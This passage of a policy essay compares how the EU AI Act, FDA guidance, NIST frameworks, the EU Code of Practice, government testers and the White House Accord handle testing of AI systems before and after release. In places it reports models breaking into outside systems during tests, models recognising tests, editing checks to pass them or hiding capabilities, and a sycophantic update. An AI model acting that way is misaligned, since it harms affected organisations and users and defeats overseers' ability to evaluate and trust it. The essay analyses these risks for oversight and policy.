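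The company could also change the product's *intended purpose*, which it defines in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The Act's data requirements depend on this purpose. If the company sold the detector only for patients up to 80, the gap would disappear. That could be a responsible choice, but busy staff might still use the detector on older patients, and Article 9 requires the company to consider such foreseeable misuse.

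Article 15 on its own would let the company advertise the 94%, but Article 13 requires the instructions to include performance for specific groups where appropriate. A table of results by age would have an empty row for patients over 80, which a hospital could notice.

According to the Act's introduction, the requirement on errors also covers labels (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* reproduces the passage). This matters for X-rays because radiologists often disagree with the labels in large public collections.

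Companies also need records of patients' characteristics to compare groups, but European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive records, such as those of ethnicity. The Act lets companies use these sensitive records to find and correct bias in high-risk systems if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must protect the records and delete them once they have corrected the bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, so a hospital could check a system for bias itself.

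### When the duties will apply

The same amendments postponed the high-risk duties. For uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the certification company DQS in March 2026, companies certify AI medical devices under medical device law alone until the duties apply.

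A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the cut-off date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The X-ray detector could stay on sale with its gap, subject to medical device law. Retraining it on more patients over 80 might count as a significant change and make all the duties apply at once, which could discourage the company from fixing the problem.

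The duties for medical devices may also shrink. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements there. Manufacturers wanted larger reductions, and the trade association MedTech Europe complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that medical devices would remain under two sets of rules while industrial AI had been exempted.

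Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, a European standard written to support a law, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The consultancy MedDeviceGuide reports that the first relevant draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025, eight months late. A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, so it is unlikely to specify how many patients over 80 a test needs. In July 2026, the EU was still citing the missing standards as a reason to postpone the duties.

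The outside bodies that will assess products are not ready either. Team-NB, an association of medical device assessors, complained that legislators had made little use of almost two years in which they could have enabled countries to start approving assessors. Existing medical device assessors have until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the Act, about six months before the duties begin.

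### What the FDA recommends

The FDA published its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. By then it had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Development and Marketing of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. MedTech Dive reported that finishing the guidance was a second-tier priority for the 2026 fiscal year. Finishing it is now a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

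Even the final guidance will not be binding. "Should" in FDA guidance marks a recommendation, and a company can take another approach that satisfies the law. Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, used stronger language about data in April 2026. MedTech Dive reports her as saying that companies are required to train AI on data that reflects the intended patients, and should validate it in those patients.

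The draft recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, and names race, ethnicity, sex and age as examples. Collecting this evidence would reveal that the X-ray company has no test results for patients over 80.

The draft also builds on ten principles of good machine learning practice, which the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021. Four of them concern expertise from several disciplines, sound software engineering, a model design that suits the data, and the performance of people and AI working together. The other six bear more directly on testing:

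- Data sets, including test sets, should represent the intended patients and be large enough to support conclusions about them (principle 3).
- Test data should be independent of training data, taking account of shared patients, equipment and sites (principle 4).
- Developers should use the best available methods to establish the right answers (principle 5).
- Tests should reflect clinical conditions and cover important subgroups (principle 8).
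- Users should receive results for appropriate subgroups and a description of known limitations (principle 9).
- Developers should monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining (principle 10).

Principle 3 would expose the missing patients more directly than Article 10(3) of the AI Act. Principle 3 names test data as well as training data, so the company could not rely on the older patients in its training set. Principle 4 would not expose them, because the sixth hospital's data is independent of the training data even though the hospital is unusual.

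Testing at several hospitals makes such an accident less likely. If one hospital in five sent its older patients to a separate unit, the chance that three hospitals picked at random all did so would be 0.8% (0.2³). The company would still need to report results by age, because the weak results for older patients could disappear in the combined average.

Both regimes would be less likely to catch a failure in a group that nobody records. Suppose the test set included all ages but only patients who already had a chest drain. Results by age, sex, race and ethnicity could all look good even if the system failed on patients without drains. Principle 8's "important subgroups" and the AI Act's duty to identify gaps could both cover those patients, but only if someone thought to check for drains. The short lists of dangerous groups that Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon want professional bodies to draw up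 would help.

### Changes planned in advance

A company that expects to improve a model after selling it can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the FDA with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*. Unlike the broader draft, this guidance is final. It dates from 4 December 2024, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, and the FDA issued another version in August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

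The X-ray company could use such a plan to add patients over 80. It might promise to retrain the model on 500 of their X-rays and release the new version only if sensitivity reaches 90% in this group and does not fall in any other group. Fox reports in *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices* that, when the FDA was developing these plans, one of its officials said they should address performance by race, ethnicity, disease severity, gender, age and geography.

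The AI Act reaches a similar result through its definition of *substantial modification*, which is a change that the company did not plan in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A planned retraining would normally fall outside this definition. In both systems, the value of the plan depends on the quality of its tests. Waymo planned its August 2025 update, which still introduced the school bus fault.

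### Is "representative" too vague?

The original Act defines 68 terms, but "representative" is not one of them. Critics have raised similar objections to Article 15. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the rules on both.

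The vagueness matters in practice because "representative" has at least two reasonable meanings. It can mean that each group has the same share of the test data as of future patients, or that the data contains enough of each group to measure how well the product works for them. Suppose a group accounts for 3% of collapsed lungs. A proportional test set of 400 collapsed lungs would include 12 from that group. Even if the detector found all 12, it could still miss up to 22% of the group's cases (the one-sided 95% confidence limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/12)).

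Collecting extra cases from the group would reduce this uncertainty, but the test set would no longer have the right proportions. The company can correct for this by reporting results for each group separately and weighting them by the groups' real shares when it calculates the overall average.

The best argument for the vague wording is that no single number would suit every product. More uncertainty is acceptable in a tool that sorts X-rays for a radiologist to read the same day than in one that sends patients home. The Act's introduction ties accuracy to the intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*). These differences between products are a good reason to leave the numbers to product-specific standards, but not to omit them altogether. Until such standards exist, two assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same test set.

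### Can documents replace tests?

Both regimes require or recommend a lot of paperwork, and a company could describe its procedures at length without measuring how its detector performs on patients over 80. Much of Article 10 concerns "practices" for managing data. The Act also lets small and medium-sized companies submit simplified technical documents, and the 2026 amendments extended this to somewhat larger ones.

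The Act provides some protection against this. Article 9 requires actual tests, and the assessor can examine the training, validation and testing data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the company's are unsatisfactory. An assessor who looked at the ages of the test patients would quickly find the gap. It is unknown whether assessors will do this routinely, because none has yet had to apply these rules to a medical device.

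Accurate records can also lead to the wrong conclusion. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, cite California's reports on how often driverless test cars hand back control. Companies test on different roads and in different conditions, so a lower count does not show that one company's cars are safer. Lin and colleagues propose that anyone who uses such data should first write down their claim, the conditions it covers, and the comparison it makes.

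The same discipline would make missing tests of the X-ray detector easier to notice. If the company had to write that the detector "finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs in adults of every age", a reader could check each part of the claim against the test data and see that nothing supports it for patients over 80.

One of the 2026 amendments requires the original company behind a high-risk system to disclose "known limitations and failure modes" to any company that takes over legal responsibility for it, for example by selling it under its own brand. The duty covers only what the original company knows, so a company that never tested its detector on patients over 80 would have no failures in that group to report.

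### Monitoring after the product is on sale

*Post-market monitoring* means collecting evidence about a product's failures once people are using it. The AI Act will require companies to have a plan for this and to update their risk assessment with what they learn. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for the plan by 2 September 2027, instead of the mandatory template originally intended. Companies must also report serious incidents, although they will continue to report injuries from medical devices under medical device law.

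In the United States, manufacturers already have to tell the FDA when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The draft guidance adds nonbinding recommendations on how companies should describe their plans for monitoring performance. Monitoring could detect a decline before it causes a reportable injury.

The X-ray company could not compare miss rates between groups of patients from reports of harm alone. Suppose hospitals report 32 missed collapsed lungs, 15 of them in patients over 80. If these patients have 15% of all collapsed lungs, their miss rate is five times that of younger patients, because (15 / 0.15) / (17 / 0.85) = 5. If they have 47%, the rates are about equal. Lin and colleagues make the same point about crash reports, which don't show how far each company's cars have driven.

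Many misses will also go unreported, because a doctor who finds the collapsed lung later, after the detector raised no alarm, may not connect the delay with the software. The company therefore needs some hospitals to check a random sample of X-rays, including those without alarms, and to record patients' ages. Outside researchers published this kind of check of Epic's sepsis model after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it.

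Monitoring can find groups that nobody thought to test, but patients can be harmed in the meantime. If the detector were used on 10,000 patients with collapsed lungs in its first year, 1,500 of them would be over 80, and it would miss about 450 of those. At the 94% sensitivity stated in the instructions, it would miss 90. Testing it before release on 60 patients over 80 with collapsed lungs would probably have found a sensitivity near 70%, with an interval from 57% to 80%, which is enough to show that the 94% figure did not apply to this age group.

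## Guidance and commitments for general-purpose models

The X-ray company could have found the gap in its test data by comparing the patients in that data with the patients its detector was meant for. The developer of a general-purpose language model can't make that comparison, because users decide the mix of tasks after release. The same model may help one person fix a program and tell another whether a rash needs a doctor. The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on a product's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose.

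Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of programming questions and 2% of health questions. Its failure rate is about 0.2% at a software company where 5% of the questions are about health, and about 1.6% at a clinic where 80% are. A test set that matches one customer's mix of questions would therefore misestimate the failure rate for the other.

Guidance for these models therefore concentrates on specific dangers, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Testers look for the most the model can do, because an attacker will keep trying until something works. If a model completes 4 of 20 hacking tasks with a simple prompt and 11 with better tools and more attempts, 11 is the more useful result. A low score can result from unskilled testing as well as from a weak model, so even 11 is a lower bound. More skilful testers might have got the model to complete 13.

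### What NIST recommends

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and covers every kind of AI system. Developers who follow it should demonstrate performance "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" and document how far the results hold beyond the conditions of development. People who did not build the system should take part in regular assessments. The organisation then decides whether "development or deployment should proceed". NIST sets no pass mark and does not check whether anyone follows the framework.

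A tester can imitate one hospital's emergency department, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to pick a few settings and leave others untested. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion to the framework, warns that current tests before release may be inadequate or may not match the setting in which people use the model. It also advises against extrapolating from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". For example, a model that passes a law exam may still give clients bad advice, because examiners designed the exam for people.

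NIST's later guidance covers how to run tests and report the results. In January 2026, NIST published draft practices for automated benchmarks, in which evaluators decide what to measure before choosing a benchmark. In a statistical report the next month, it distinguished a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, its accuracy on those questions is 80%. Its accuracy on similar questions is also estimated at 80%, but with a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. Neither figure measures accuracy on other kinds of questions, which users will also ask.

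### What is binding in the EU

Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The heaviest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is in this group. Developers must evaluate these models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", though the Act does not list specific tests. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

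The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, names four dangers that developers must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, hacking, and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the chapter promise "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" of these dangers. They also promise open-ended testing to look for "unexpected behaviours". Of the chapter's requirements, this testing is the most likely to reveal a failure mode that nobody has named. Testers must try to prevent the model from deceiving them or hiding what it can do. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified people.

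A signatory to the Code may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but it writes its own criteria for that judgment. Two companies could therefore get the same result from the same test and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the Code.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Code has some indirect force because it is the simplest way to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards exist.

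The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so its strongest powers apply mainly to models that people already use.

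### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first prominent use of these powers concerns the 2026 incidents in which models broke into outside systems during tests. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

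Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption looks weaker for any model that was already on sale when its maker tested it. The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't fit a test that reached the internet by mistake very well. If the exemption applies, the EU's rules would cover a model that hacks a company for a customer but not one that hacks the same company during a test before release.

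### Government testers and their access

The UK and US government institutes test models for dangerous abilities and try to defeat their safeguards. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their public release. This access depends on the developers' consent. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

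UK AISI's October study of attacks on outsiders included GPT-6 Astra and several recent Claude models, so the institute still had some access. But testing a model that is already on sale, though it can lead to better safeguards, comes too late to inform the decision to release it.

In the United States, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out a voluntary process, which President Trump ordered in June:

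1. A developer asks the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The head of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of hacking abilities.
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can improve their defences early.

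The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. A model becomes "covered" only through its hacking abilities, so flattering users or helping with biological weapons would not qualify it. The order also rules out using this process to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a bad result gives the government no new legal power to stop a release.

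The White House can still influence a release without that power. It has paused at least one AI deployment, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #173*. This kind of intervention is harder for developers to prepare for than a published rule, because they can't know in advance which result would trigger it.

The government finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of advocacy groups objected in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement reached after a freedom of information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

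Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise tune their models on them. But the government could publish the procedure, including who gets access, for how long, and what happens after a bad result, without revealing any questions.

The main US testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is also small. It is part of the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a centre that has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and was recently asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring it more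 money. Publishing its research again would ease the critics' fear, whichever office the centre reports to.

### A release that Anthropic delayed

Developers have sometimes changed a release because of what they found. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's latest model (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic had found that its *misuse classifiers*, programs that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It also limited its staff's use of a new model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

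The evidence for the finding is Amodei's own account. CyberScoop reports no error rates for the classifiers, so a reader can't tell how far they fell short or hold another company to the same standard. The delay is easier to verify, and it is more convincing than a promise because Anthropic gave something up by delaying.

Anthropic documented an earlier decision more fully. In April 2026 it published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected technology partners access to the model, because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a broad release. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE, a centre at the University of Maryland, describes the aim as giving defenders a head start before other developers had similar models.

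CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. This shows OpenAI's willingness to block a release better than its promises after the GPT-4o update did, but it doesn't show whether testers' doubts alone would be enough to block one.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This precaution is sensible when a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

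### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that these controls work, have an independent outsider assess them too, and make a board committee responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed.

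The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to those listed by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
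| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The auditors must be in place a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have no agreed standard to audit against. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any models.

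It is also unclear what the auditors will examine. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said they would "monitor model safety", while under the accord they are to assess whether a company's controls work. An auditor could confirm that a company ran all its planned tests without noticing that the model recognised them as tests. To detect this, the auditor would need access to the model and its reasoning as well as the company's records.

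Anthropic says it has given outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its models, CyberScoop reports. The evaluators include METR and SecureBio, which test models for dangerous abilities, and the consulting firm Accenture. This access makes a thorough check possible, but others still need to see the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. The accord sets no deadline for publishing any audit.

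### Can tests before release be enough?

Bengio and colleagues doubt that tests before release can reliably reveal every danger. Models can recognise tests, and they increasingly exploit loopholes in them. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its checks might edit the checks instead of fixing the program. The resulting high score would make the model look more capable than it is.

These are strong reasons to keep looking for failures after release, but weaker reasons to test less beforehand, since tests led companies to add safeguards in 2025. Some failures that tests missed, such as the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update, were also easy to anticipate.

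Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. Requiring developers to run and publish tests is less likely to lock in a bad measure than requiring a particular safeguard, because developers can replace a poor test without redesigning the model.

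### The case for gradual release

Developers often argue that they should release models gradually and learn from real use. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology, and that learning from real use was a critical part of making it safer.

Testing before release can miss a rare failure that would occur many times a day in use. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 3,000 typical conversations has about a 3% chance of including such an answer. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 harmful answers daily, and a release to 1% of its users would produce about 10.

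People are harmed both before the first report reaches the developer and while the developer investigates. If each harmful answer has a 5% chance of being reported, it takes 20 such answers on average to get the first report (1 / 0.05). The table assumes that the developer takes three days to withdraw the model.

| Harmful answers | Full release | Release to 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the first report, on average | 20 | 20 |
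| During the next three days | 3,000 | 30 |
| Total | 3,020 | 50 |

Gradual release prevents nearly all of the harm in this example, but the first 20 cases still happen, over two days instead of half an hour. That may be acceptable if the harm is a bad restaurant recommendation. But if each case is a death or a successful attack on a power grid, the developer needs to find the failure before anyone uses the model.

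The calculation also assumes that users recognise the failure. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 was a small release of this kind, in which the faulty update looked good because users liked the flattery. If people reported only one harmful answer in 1,000, the 1% release would run for about 100 days before the first report. Developers who rely on gradual release therefore need to search the conversations for failures themselves, as OpenAI does when it checks its forecasts against real use.

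### Who bears the risk

Critics of gradual release object that it finds failures by letting them harm users. This objection is strongest when people don't know they are using a new version or can't judge its answers. Developers can partly address it by asking for volunteers, telling them what remains untested, and starting with people who can cope with a failure. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview to technology partners came close to this.

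Volunteers can't consent on behalf of other people, though. A child crossing in front of a school bus has not agreed to help test a driverless car, nor has the owner of a hacked database agreed to help test a language model. Volunteers may also use a model differently from the public, so a problem-free trial with security experts is weak evidence of how the model will respond to a lonely teenager.

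Delaying a model's release can also harm the public. If a model can find security flaws, keeping it from defenders leaves those flaws open for longer. Releasing it to defenders first, as the executive order envisages, reduces this harm without giving attackers the same access. Releasing a model to a small group first helps less when the model would mainly benefit ordinary users, because they still have to wait.

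### Harm before any release

Even a perfect check on the day of release would come too late for some failures, because companies use new models internally first. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed", as Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'*. In incidents in 2026, models reached outside systems during the developers' own tests, including an internal research model at Anthropic.

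The rules differ in how well they cover the period before a model's release. Signatories of the EU Code must judge the risks acceptable before they sell a model and before they continue to develop or use it. The White House Accord covers training as well as deployment. The US executive order counts its 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, so a company could use a model internally for months before the government saw it.

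A company can test a model in isolation first, then let a few employees use it without access to live systems, and widen access as the results come in. It couldn't follow a ban on all internal use before testing, because it has to run the model to test it. Internal use also makes failures easier to catch, because the company can monitor every action. In the earlier example, if monitoring caught half of the harmful answers instead of 5%, the company would detect the first one after an average of two harmful answers instead of 20.

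Anthropic plans to experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to train others, according to CyberScoop. Amodei would go further and block companies from training and deploying new models until they had developed matching safeguards. He suggested that new legislation could let CAISSI decide when such a pause is warranted. Such a law would let the government tester act before a model's release, which it has no power to do now. But CAISSI would need far more staff and money to judge several companies' models while they were still in training.
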